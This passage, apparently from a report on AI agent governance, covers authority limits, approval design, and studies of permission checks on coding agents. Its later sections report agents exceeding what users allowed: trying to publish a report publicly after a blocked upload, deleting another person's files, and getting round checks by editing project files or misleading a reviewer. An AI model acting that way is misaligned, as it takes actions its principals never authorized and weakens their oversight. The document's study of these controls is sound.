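The table below sorts eight decisions that the retailer's agent makes or proposes. Stakes are low if the plausible loss is up to £5,000, medium if it is up to £100,000, and high if it is more than that.

| Decision | Level | Stakes | Ambiguity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder £500 of dish soap | Operational | Low | Low | High; the soap will sell eventually |
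| Reorder £60,000 of last year's most popular toy for Christmas | Operational | Medium | High | Low once the toys ship |
| Delete supplier records that look like duplicates | Operational | High | Low | Low without a recent backup |
| Refuse a sole trader a £3,000 advance after checking the owner's personal credit | Operational | Low for the retailer, high for the trader | Medium | Medium; a later payment may come too late |
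| Raise the reorder point for all cleaning products | Management-level | Medium | Medium | High; the retailer can restore the old rule and sell the extra stock |
| Accept a 5 percent discount in return for a two-year minimum purchase | Management-level | High | Medium | Low |
| Test a new own-brand range in three stores for three months | Strategic | Low | High | High |
| Move half of all purchasing to one supplier | Strategic | High | High | Low |

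The scores are judgments, and the retailer may find that some are wrong. Deleting duplicate records scores high for stakes, though it seems routine, because the same command could delete every supplier's record. Losing one record would be a nuisance, but the agent buys about £55,000 of stock a day, so a week without any supplier records could leave shelves empty. If the retailer had a tested backup that staff could restore within an hour, the same command would score low for stakes and high for reversibility.

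The toy order follows the same procedure as the soap order, but past sales are a poor guide to which toy children will want this year. For much the same reason, Nike's planners came to treat new shoes differently from shoes that sold reliably.

### Why level is a poor guide to harm

The table also supports the main objection to sorting decisions by level. Both the four operational decisions and the two strategic ones range from low to high stakes. A single deletion, though clearly operational, could do more damage than a failed trial of own-brand products, which the retailer can drop after three months and learn from before committing more money. An organization that let its agent handle every operational decision and sent every strategic one to the board would waste the board's time on the trial and leave the database exposed. On this view, an overseer should ignore level and consider only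 how much harm a decision could do.

But stakes alone don't tell an overseer what to check. Suppose the agent proposes paying a £200,000 invoice to a supplier's new bank account, and also proposes spending £200,000 to launch an own-brand range in every store. The possible loss is the same. A clerk can check the payment by phoning the supplier on a number the retailer already has and asking whether the account is right. The question has a definite answer, and the clerk needs no special knowledge of the business. To check the launch, someone has to examine the sales forecast, ask what would have to be true for the range to make money, and consider what else the retailer could do with £200,000. Two capable people might still disagree, as with Anthony's legal budget.

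A decision's level mainly determines what kind of review can work, and its stakes determine how much of that review it needs. The phone call makes sense for a £200,000 payment, but for a £500 payment to a regular supplier it may cost more than it saves. Reviewing the own-brand trial in three stores requires the same sort of questions as reviewing the full launch, but one manager could ask them in an afternoon.

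This reply fails for decisions such as the deletion. Reviewing a sample of completed actions makes sense for soap orders, but even reviewing every completed action wouldn't help with a deletion that has already wiped out the supplier records. When the stakes are high and an action is hard to reverse, the check has to happen beforehand, or software has to block the action altogether. Stakes and reversibility therefore affect the kind of oversight needed as well as the amount.

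The Christmas toy order is also an awkward case. It is operational, but buyers disagree about it and nobody will know who was right until January, so a reviewer has to question the forecast, much as they would for a strategic proposal. The ambiguity score predicts the need for this kind of review better than the decision's level does, here and in most other cases where the two conflict.

Unlike the scores, a decision's level shows whether it sets the terms for later decisions, as a new reorder point does, and who ought to be able to authorize it. An organization should therefore use the scores to decide how and when to review a decision, and the level to decide who may authorize it. This approach still misses the pattern at Cisco and Zillow, where low-stakes decisions added up to a strategic commitment that would never have appeared on a list of single decisions.

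### Decisions about people

An organization's own losses are a poor measure of a decision's stakes when others bear most of the harm. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, published by ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, explains the method. The department took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. Where the figures differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

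Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and was out of work for the other half would have a yearly income of $26,000. Averaging turns this into $1,000 a fortnight. The person would then appear to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, despite having reported everything correctly.

Raising debts this way broke the Social Security Act. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at $1.73 billion, against more than 400,000 people, or at most about $4,300 each on average. That is a trivial sum for a government department, but ACS reports that people took out loans or drew down their retirement savings to pay, and a later refund doesn't fully undo that.

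Each debt was an operational decision, one of a great many made by applying a rule. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct, because the mistake was the higher-level decision to use averages. Sorting decisions by level would have helped, since it would have pointed to a legal review of the rule itself. If the department had instead sorted them by its own possible losses, it would have seen little need to check individual debts.

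The department also relied on the people who received the notices to find its mistakes. It did nothing to investigate discrepancies before demanding explanations, according to the royal commission's report (quoted in JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). According to the same report, some people undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they could not prove otherwise. Any error rate based on successful complaints would therefore have been too low.

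More information would not have been enough either. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary on the Australian financial regulator's website. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of the process. It also recommended that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that they stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise.

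Organizational level matters somewhat in company law, since directors answer for a company's major decisions, but laws on automated decisions often depend instead on how a decision affects a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the article prohibits these decisions in principle, with exceptions such as explicit consent, and that the prohibition applies even if no one objects. An automated loan refusal can fall under Article 22 even if the loan is small for the bank.

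A decision may still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person approves it at the end. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. Banks used the scores to decide whether to grant loans, but the court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, interprets this finding as the reason the score counted as a decision. The phrase "draws strongly" doesn't specify a percentage, so a company can't tell exactly how often its staff must depart from an agent's recommendations to count as making the decisions themselves.

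The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by what they do to people. Its high-risk uses, listed in *Annex III* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), include filtering job applications, allocating tasks to workers based on their behavior, scoring a person's credit, and granting or reclaiming public benefits. The list would cover an AI system that did Robodebt's job but not one that recommended buying a competitor, however much money was involved.

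*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, override it and stop it safely. The strictest check applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for police and border control. Identifying one face is a highly operational decision, but a mistake could have serious consequences for the person identified.

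Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices from August 2, 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. By October 2026, only one of the harmonized standards had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

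Companies can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding human approval. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. Human involvement can affect the classification only as evidence that the system's task is minor, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory one. The draft also treats several linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so companies can't avoid the category by splitting a decision into harmless-looking steps. The Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, classifies a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk even though a case handler investigates each one, because the flag determines who faces delay and further scrutiny.

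If the retailer operated in the EU, these rules could affect its agent's refusal of a £3,000 advance. The draft guidelines count sole traders as natural persons, so a system that scored the owner's personal credit would probably be high-risk. According to an example in the draft, a system that used only the business's accounts would not be high-risk. Annex III does not list any of the other seven decisions in the retailer's table, including the plan to move half of its purchasing to one supplier.

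## Setting limits on what an agent may authorize

Once an organization has sorted its agent's decisions, it must decide which ones the agent may authorize and who authorizes the rest. Many organizations already do this for their staff with a delegation-of-authority table. Each row covers one kind of commitment, such as purchases, refunds or hiring, and gives the most that each job holder may approve. A store manager might be able to approve up to £1,000 of repairs, a regional manager £20,000 and the finance director £250,000. Anything larger goes to the board, which also reserves some decisions for itself, such as buying another company, whatever they cost.

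An agent's authority limit is a written boundary on what it may do without asking. Software should enforce this limit where possible. Governments publish the limits they set for their own officials, and these cover much more than amounts of money.

### Warrants and purchasing thresholds

US federal agencies buy through contracting officers, who can commit the government only within the authority they are given. *Subpart 1.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, requires agencies to give each officer clear written limits and to make those limits easy for the public to find. Under *1.603-3 Appointment*, the officer's certificate of appointment, usually called a warrant, states any limits beyond those in the law.

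A warrant ends when the agency sends a termination letter, or automatically if the certificate provides for that. SamSearch's *Selection, appointment, and termination of appointment*, a summary of the rules, gives reassignment and unsatisfactory performance as typical reasons and adds that an agency can't end a warrant retroactively. Withdrawing an AI agent's authority likewise prevents new orders but doesn't cancel those it has already placed.

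US federal agencies must follow more procedure for larger purchases. They can buy without asking for competing bids below the micro-purchase threshold, and can use a shorter procedure below the simplified acquisition threshold, as the National Law Review explains. Since October 2025 the two thresholds have been $15,000 and $350,000. The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* also lists exceptions to the micro-purchase threshold, such as $2,000 for construction work under federal wage rules and $25,000 for domestic purchases that support certain emergency operations. The threshold for ordinary purchases was $2,500 in 1994, and a fixed limit like this becomes stricter as prices rise unless someone updates it.

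The regulation encourages agency heads to give micro-purchase authority to the employees who will use the goods. Someone who prints all day probably knows more about toner than a contracting officer, and a bad choice costs little.

### Spending that needs consent at any price

The UK Treasury also sets spending limits for each government department, but spending that is "novel, contentious or repercussive" needs its consent whatever the amount. The Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* gives the limit for such spending as £0 and includes plans to raise the main limits for most departments in 2026–27.

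The government guide *Spending controls* (2026) gives an example of each type. Using AI is novel for a department with no in-house expertise in it. Giving a new contract to a supplier that has had bad press is contentious. Licensing a popular product in a way that sets a precedent is repercussive, because it could create costs elsewhere in the public sector.

The Treasury treats these as reserved decisions, which only named people or bodies may authorize, regardless of the proposer's record. A similar rule would have suited the shop in Anthropic's office, where a spending limit would not have stopped the onion contract because it was too small.

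Such a rule is hard to apply because somebody has to notice that a proposal is novel. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) leaves this to each department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending. What counts as novel depends on the department, since buying military equipment is routine for the Ministry of Defence but not for the Department for Transport. To support the officials' judgment, the Treasury lists spending that always counts, and auditors can challenge a wrong decision afterwards. An agent with the same rule might fail to recognize the cases the rule is for, as both agents did with the onions.

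For some categories of spending, HM Treasury's *Delegated authority guidance* requires departments to treat a transaction as novel, contentious or repercussive unless it meets every agreed criterion. This suits agents better than a rule that relies on them to recognize unusual transactions. Software allows only the kinds of order on a list, and everything else requires escalation, which means passing the decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. People will have to deal with some harmless but unusual orders as a result.

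Several of the Treasury's rules for ordinary limits would also help with agents. A department must count the whole cost of a commitment over its life, including the most it could spend on any optional part. A two-year contract at £1,500 a month therefore counts as £36,000, although no single payment would exceed a £2,000 limit. Naming a preferred bidder can count as a commitment before anyone signs, because it makes backing out harder. An agent can create the same problem by sending a supplier an encouraging e-mail.

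The Treasury must also confirm its approval in writing, and a department can't take silence as consent. An agent that goes ahead because its manager hasn't replied within an hour is treating silence as consent, which is risky when the manager may be at lunch and not have seen the request.

### Separating proposals from approval

The Treasury's rule puts proposing and consenting in different hands. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, argued that organizations survive partly by doing this wherever the people who make important decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences. They divided a decision into four steps:

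- **Initiation** is proposing how to use resources.
- **Ratification** is choosing which proposals go ahead.
- **Implementation** is carrying them out.
- **Monitoring** is measuring how well the people responsible performed, and rewarding them accordingly.

The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, because they have detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. Other people should approve and monitor it. Someone can propose one decision and approve another, but shouldn't have sole control of every step of the same decision. Accountants apply this principle when they recommend that the person who bills customers should not record their payments.

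Small firms often let one person both propose and approve decisions. Fama and Jensen explained that this can work when that person owns the firm, because the owner bears the losses from bad decisions. An AI agent loses no money when an order goes wrong, so their argument implies that it shouldn't both propose and approve anything important.

A manager can satisfy this requirement by setting the ordering rule and its limits, which ratifies a whole class of orders in advance, instead of approving every order of dish soap. The agent can then initiate and implement orders within that class while someone else monitors the results. But the agent must not be able to change the rule, raise its own limit or edit the figures that people use to judge it.

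Fama and Jensen drew their conclusions from the kinds of organization that survive and did not measure how much money the separation saves. Their main concern was self-interest, and they argued that outside directors restrain managers partly because the directors have reputations to protect. A second AI agent has no comparable stake and may not provide an independent check, just as the chief executive agent in Anthropic's shop did not.

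### What directors cannot hand over

Fama and Jensen observed that shareholders in a large company generally keep a vote on board membership, the choice of auditor, mergers and new share issues. The board delegates most other decisions but keeps the right to approve major policies and to hire, pay and dismiss the top managers.

UK company law gives directors personal duties, which they still owe when someone else does the work. WilmerHale's *AI and Directors' Duties* (2026) sets out the main duties in the Companies Act 2006, including acting within the company's constitution, exercising independent judgment, and using reasonable care, skill and diligence. The law has no general list of decisions that directors must make themselves, although statute reserves a few for the board, such as approving the annual accounts.

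Whether directors can delegate a task depends on the company's constitution. The standard articles that many UK companies use let directors delegate their powers to "such person or committee" as they think fit, and allow that person to delegate further only if the directors say so. It is unclear whether an AI agent could count as a "person". An analysis published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2020) suggests that a company could settle this by writing the use of AI into its constitution. Directors who relied on such a clause would be acting within their powers.

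Directors would still have to exercise independent judgment. The law doesn't prohibit boards from using AI as an aid, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, but adopting it without proper governance exposes them to legal risk. A board can ask an agent to analyze a merger, but if the directors approve whatever it recommends without understanding the proposal, a clause in the company's constitution is unlikely to protect them.

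Some lawyers read South African law more strictly. According to IT-Online, an article published by the University of Fort Hare in December 2025 argues that South African directors can delegate these duties only to a human being or a juristic person, such as a company, which would rule out an AI system. The article is an academic argument, not a court ruling.

Directors may also be responsible for agents they have never heard of. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites British, Australian and American authorities for the view that directors must keep themselves informed and maintain systems that report serious risks to the board. It concludes that directors ought to know about harm from agents that staff use without approval. Blycha and colleagues are arguing for their own system of registering agents, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the basic duty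 is much older than AI.

The British retailer's directors can therefore let an agent order soap, provided they make sure somebody competent supervises the arrangement. The agent can also draft the plan to move half of all purchasing to one supplier, but the directors themselves have to understand that plan well enough to reject it.

### When approval costs more than it saves

Requiring approval has drawbacks, even though tight limits look cautious. The economists Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat measured some of these drawbacks in a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. The experiment involved 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought everyday supplies such as paper and pens for public offices. Officers normally needed a government auditor to approve the paperwork before the state would pay for a purchase.

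The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group got more autonomy, including cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents an auditor could demand. Another could earn bonuses for getting good value. A third group got both, and the fourth carried on as before.

Officers with more autonomy paid about 9 percent less, and the quality of what they bought was no worse. Bonuses had little effect overall. Autonomy saved the most where auditors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Where auditors didn't cause delays, autonomy made less difference, but bonuses did bring prices down. Requiring approval seems to have raised prices mainly because some auditors were slow to give it.

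VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, suggests that governments combine more freedom for officials with rigorous audits after purchases. That works for paper and pens because an auditor can easily compare what two offices paid for the same box. The experiment is much weaker evidence about purchases that are hard to compare or judge afterwards.

A 9 percent saving on the retailer's £20 million of reorders would be £1.8 million a year, but the retailer shouldn't expect a saving close to that unless its own approvals are as slow as those in Punjab. An AI agent also poses a different risk from Punjab's six hundred procurement officers, because it can repeat the same mistake in every order, whereas the officers' mistakes vary.

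The retailer can at least estimate how much staff time approval takes. If approving an order takes five minutes, approving all 40,000 takes more than 3,300 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. If only the 3 percent of orders above some limit need approval, the work falls to 100 hours.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Instructing an agent to keep orders below £2,000 is a weak limit, because the agent might misread the instruction, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a supplier's e-mail that contradicts it. Blycha and colleagues refer to published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took unauthorized, irreversible actions.

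The ordering system should enforce the limit. If the limit is £2,000, the system can reject a £2,001 order whatever reasons the agent gives. The agent must also have no other way to place an order. Knight Capital had an account limit, but it did not stop orders because it was not connected to the order router.

An agent gains access to other systems through credentials, such as passwords or digital tokens, and an organization can limit these to what the task requires. To reorder soap, the retailer's agent needs to read stock levels and create orders with approved suppliers. Its credentials should not let it delete suppliers or change their bank details, and they should expire when the task or the period of authority ends.

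Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, recommends separating permission to read records from permission to change them, and recording both in a "delegation contract". This internal document, which is not a legal agreement, names the person accountable for the agent and states what the agent may and may not do, what evidence it needs before acting, and when it must stop. A senior manager has to approve the agent's level of autonomy before the agent can change records or contact anyone outside the organization.

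Holmström's reason is that an agent's success at one step of a job is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next. An agent that drafts good replies to billing questions may still mishandle a customer who mentions hardship. Organizations can also hand over authority unintentionally. If staff review an agent's drafts on a screen with a "send" button, and managers reward them for speed, they may soon send drafts without properly checking them, leaving the agent to decide what customers are told.

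Blycha and colleagues point out that technical permission doesn't settle who had the right to grant it. A log may show that the agent's credentials allowed it to change a supplier's payment terms, but not that anyone with authority over those terms had agreed. An organization also can't count on its internal limits to protect it from claims by outsiders. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A check that runs after the agent has made a promise to a customer may come too late.

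Agents can also delegate to other agents, commonly by splitting up a task and giving the parts to sub-agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), warns that in a long chain each agent may pass on an instruction without questioning it, so a small misunderstanding at the top can spread far down the chain.

A sub-agent should never have more authority than its parent. Under a similar Treasury rule, a public body that answers to a department should generally have limits no higher than the department's. Unlike the Treasury, an agent shouldn't be able to make exceptions.

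An agent and its sub-agents have to draw on a single shared allowance. If each sub-agent simply received a copy of its parent's limit, an agent that may spend £120,000 a day could create ten sub-agents that together spend £1.2 million a day. The retailer should also treat an agent and all its sub-agents as one decision-maker when separating proposals from approval, so that an agent can't create its own approver.

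### Delegation envelopes

Software can easily check spending limits and lists of approved suppliers, but it has more difficulty with conditions such as whether a request is clear or whether the evidence for an action is good enough. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an organization has authorized in advance. The envelope can take these uncertain conditions into account.

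An action has to meet four conditions. It must fit the task, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted method and fall within the agent's institutional authority. In slightly simplified notation, the envelope is

$$D = \{a \in A : \Pr[\text{action } a \text{ meets all four conditions}] \geq \alpha(R(a))\}$$

*A* is the set of actions open to the agent, *R(a)* is the severity of an action, and *α* is the confidence required at that severity. The required confidence never falls as severity rises. If the estimated probability is below *α*, the agent must ask someone or not take the action.

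Suppose the retailer requires 90 percent confidence for a £100 order and 99 percent for a £2,000 one. The agent is 97 percent sure that an order meets each of the four conditions. If the conditions are independent, the chance that it meets all four is 0.97 to the fourth power, or about 89 percent. The agent would have to ask even about the £100 order.

Severity can include more than money. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending an e-mail outside the organization, than on drafting an e-mail or flagging a record. The retailer can include this in the formula by giving irreversible actions a higher severity score.

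The formula's weak point is the agent's probability estimate. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. If an agent reports 99 percent confidence but is right only 90 percent of the time, 100 of every 1,000 orders it authorizes will break a condition, rather than the expected 10. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be inaccurate and that agents or users could manipulate them. They have not tested the formula in practice, and both are executives at a company that develops related software.

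The formula also requires the most confidence where confidence is hardest to check. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one action in a thousand breaks a condition, a tester needs about 3,000 similar cases with no failures. The retailer's agent places that many reorders in four weeks. It proposes 600 changes to terms and rules a year, so collecting enough of those would take five years. Strategic proposals would take 500 years at six a year, so nobody can verify a claim of 99.9 percent confidence in a strategic decision this way.

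The retailer can still have the agent stop and ask when it has low confidence in an order that its limits would allow, but high confidence should never let the agent exceed a limit.

Armesto and Kolb also show that an organization can't judge a sequence of actions by checking each one separately. For example, a user might be allowed to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. Separate checks can also miss risk that builds up over many permitted steps, so the envelope needs rules for the whole sequence.

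### The retailer's authority table

The simplest rule of this kind is a cumulative limit, which caps the total effect of the decisions an agent may make over a period. The retailer lets its agent spend up to £2,000 per order and £120,000 per day. The full table also covers the other decisions the retailer has sorted.

| Commitment | What the agent may do alone | Who authorizes the rest |
|---|---|---|
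| Reorders from approved suppliers | Spend up to £2,000 per order and £120,000 per day, including orders by sub-agents | A buyer up to £20,000; the purchasing director above that |
| Supplier records | Correct addresses and phone numbers | The data manager, for deletions and new bank details |
| Advances to suppliers | Recommend | The finance manager, for refusals as well as grants |
| Reorder points and other ordering rules | Propose | The purchasing director |
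| Contracts with a minimum purchase or lasting over a year | Propose | The finance director up to £250,000 over the contract's life; the board above that |
| New product ranges | Propose | The commercial director for a small trial; the board for a launch in every store |
| A major shift of purchasing between suppliers | Propose | The board |
| Anything not listed | Nothing | The purchasing director, who decides whether it needs to go higher |

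The purchasing director therefore has to authorize the £60,000 Christmas toy order, and the data manager has to authorize any deletion of supplier records, although both decisions are operational. Refusing an advance also requires a person, because a wrong refusal mainly hurts the supplier.

The daily limit lets the agent spend roughly twice its average of about £55,000 a day. Without that limit, a fault could be very expensive even if no order exceeded £2,000. An agent that placed one £2,000 order every second would commit the retailer to £7.2 million in an hour, more than a third of the retailer's normal annual spending on reorders. With the limit, the ordering system would stop the agent after 60 orders, or one minute.

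The limit will sometimes stop legitimate orders, most likely in the weeks before Christmas. The purchasing director could raise it to £200,000 for December and set an end date in the ordering system so that it falls again automatically. The whole table should also expire after a year. If nobody renews it, the agent's orders go to the buyers for approval, which should soon prompt someone to review it.

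Each approver also needs a named deputy for holidays and illness. Without one, urgent orders would wait for days, and staff would be tempted to share passwords or raise the agent's limits.

These limits contain sudden, large errors far better than errors that build up slowly. A fault that added 5 percent to every reorder would raise the agent's average daily spending only to £57,750. Almost all orders would remain below £2,000 and the daily total would be less than half the limit, so the ordering system would accept them until somebody checked the agent's purchases.

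## Reviewing routine actions

The retailer's limits would let through a fault that adds 5 percent to every reorder, so somebody also has to review the orders. The retailer can do this in four ways. A buyer can approve each order before the agent places it. Software can check every order and pass the doubtful ones to a buyer. A buyer can check a sample of orders after the agent has placed them. Or a manager can approve the rule or plan that generates the orders, such as the formula for restocking cleaning products, instead of the individual orders.

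Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer.

### Why only exceptions should go to a person

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models how a firm should divide knowledge among its staff. Workers run into problems during production, and it takes time to learn to solve a type of problem or to ask someone else for the answer. In the model, the workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems, and a smaller number of specialists learn the rare or difficult ones. It isn't worth teaching everyone to solve a rare problem when one specialist can solve it for many workers.

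This only works if few problems reach the specialists, because each one takes up their time. If workers meet *n* problems a year and pass on a share *q* of them, and each takes a specialist *h* hours, the specialists need *n* × *q* × *h* hours. Suppose a buyer at the retailer needs half an hour to look into an order properly, and the buyers have 600 hours a year in total for this work. They can look into 3 percent of the 40,000 orders. If every order reached them, they would have 54 seconds for each.

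Ide and Talamàs (2023) add AI agents to an economy of this kind, both as workers who do routine tasks and as solvers who handle exceptions. The retailer could likewise use one AI system to place orders and another to check them, but a person would still have to answer for the result. According to a talk summary from Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano expects some experts to direct many AI systems at once but argues that AI can't hold authority itself, partly because of the question of who pays when an agent breaches a contract.

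*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg) reports that early empirical research has supported many of the main implications of such models. But a worker in the model knows when a problem is too hard. An agent that mistakes a case of 24 bottles for a single bottle will order 24 times as many bottles as needed without noticing anything unusual, so it will not ask for help. The retailer therefore needs a way to find exceptions that doesn't rely on the agent to recognize them.

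### Approving every action

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows the user a command and waits for permission to run it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, but adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which users would be right to approve.

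To see whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which an AI model checks commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

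Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, while interrupting more than a thousand people dozens of times each.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command wiped a database. The article gives no figure for how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Fatigue would explain why testers caught fewer harmful commands as a session went on, but some of the drop may be because people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Developers protecting their own work would probably catch more than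 13.6 percent, but even at four times that rate they would still be well behind auto mode on this test.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

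People who face too many approval prompts may stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both called it a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Some users turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them.

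*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A developer who approves "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever is in that script, and can't find out what that is by reading the prompt more carefully. A buyer approving an order would have the same problem if the prompt gave a product code and a quantity but not the current stock.

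A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that a person wants the agent to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that they may keep approving requests because of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with their work.

People can do much better when there are few prompts and the consequences are easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The results imply that participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60 percent of these. Because they made up more than a third of all the actions, participants had good reason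 to stay alert. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The retailer's buyers would be closer to the testers' situation, because nearly all the orders they saw would be fine.

If reviewers tire as their workload grows, sending them every action can be less safe than sending them fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows this in a simulation. The result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, so it doesn't show how quickly real buyers would.

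### Automated checks with escalation

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of the check. It skipped read-only actions and edits to files inside the user's project. An AI model reviewed everything else. The model saw the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to approve something. It first made a quick yes-or-no judgment that leaned toward blocking, then reasoned more carefully about anything it had flagged.

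The careful step cut false alarms from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. But it also raised the share of risky actions that the check missed, from 6.6 to 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

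When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limit matters because an agent's next attempt may be no safer. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it.

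OpenAI, another AI company, uses a similar check in its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can reach. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and asked the user about the other 3, whereas in manual mode it would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewing agent caught 90.3 percent of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped. However, Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled it into approving commands, and that it offers no protection against an agent that hides its intentions.

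These checks are now standard in recent versions of Claude Code, which start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Independent tests have produced much worse results on ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 scenarios that were deliberately unclear about what the agent was permitted to do. The system missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the agent's permission, partly because agents could get the same result by editing project files, which the check didn't examine. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because their scenarios were very different from ordinary use.

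*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in November, explains why such checks fail. In tests of the same kind of task on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, the automated checks approved between 54 and 93 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent proposed deleting some that belonged to another person. The check approved this because the user had never said whose files the agent could delete.

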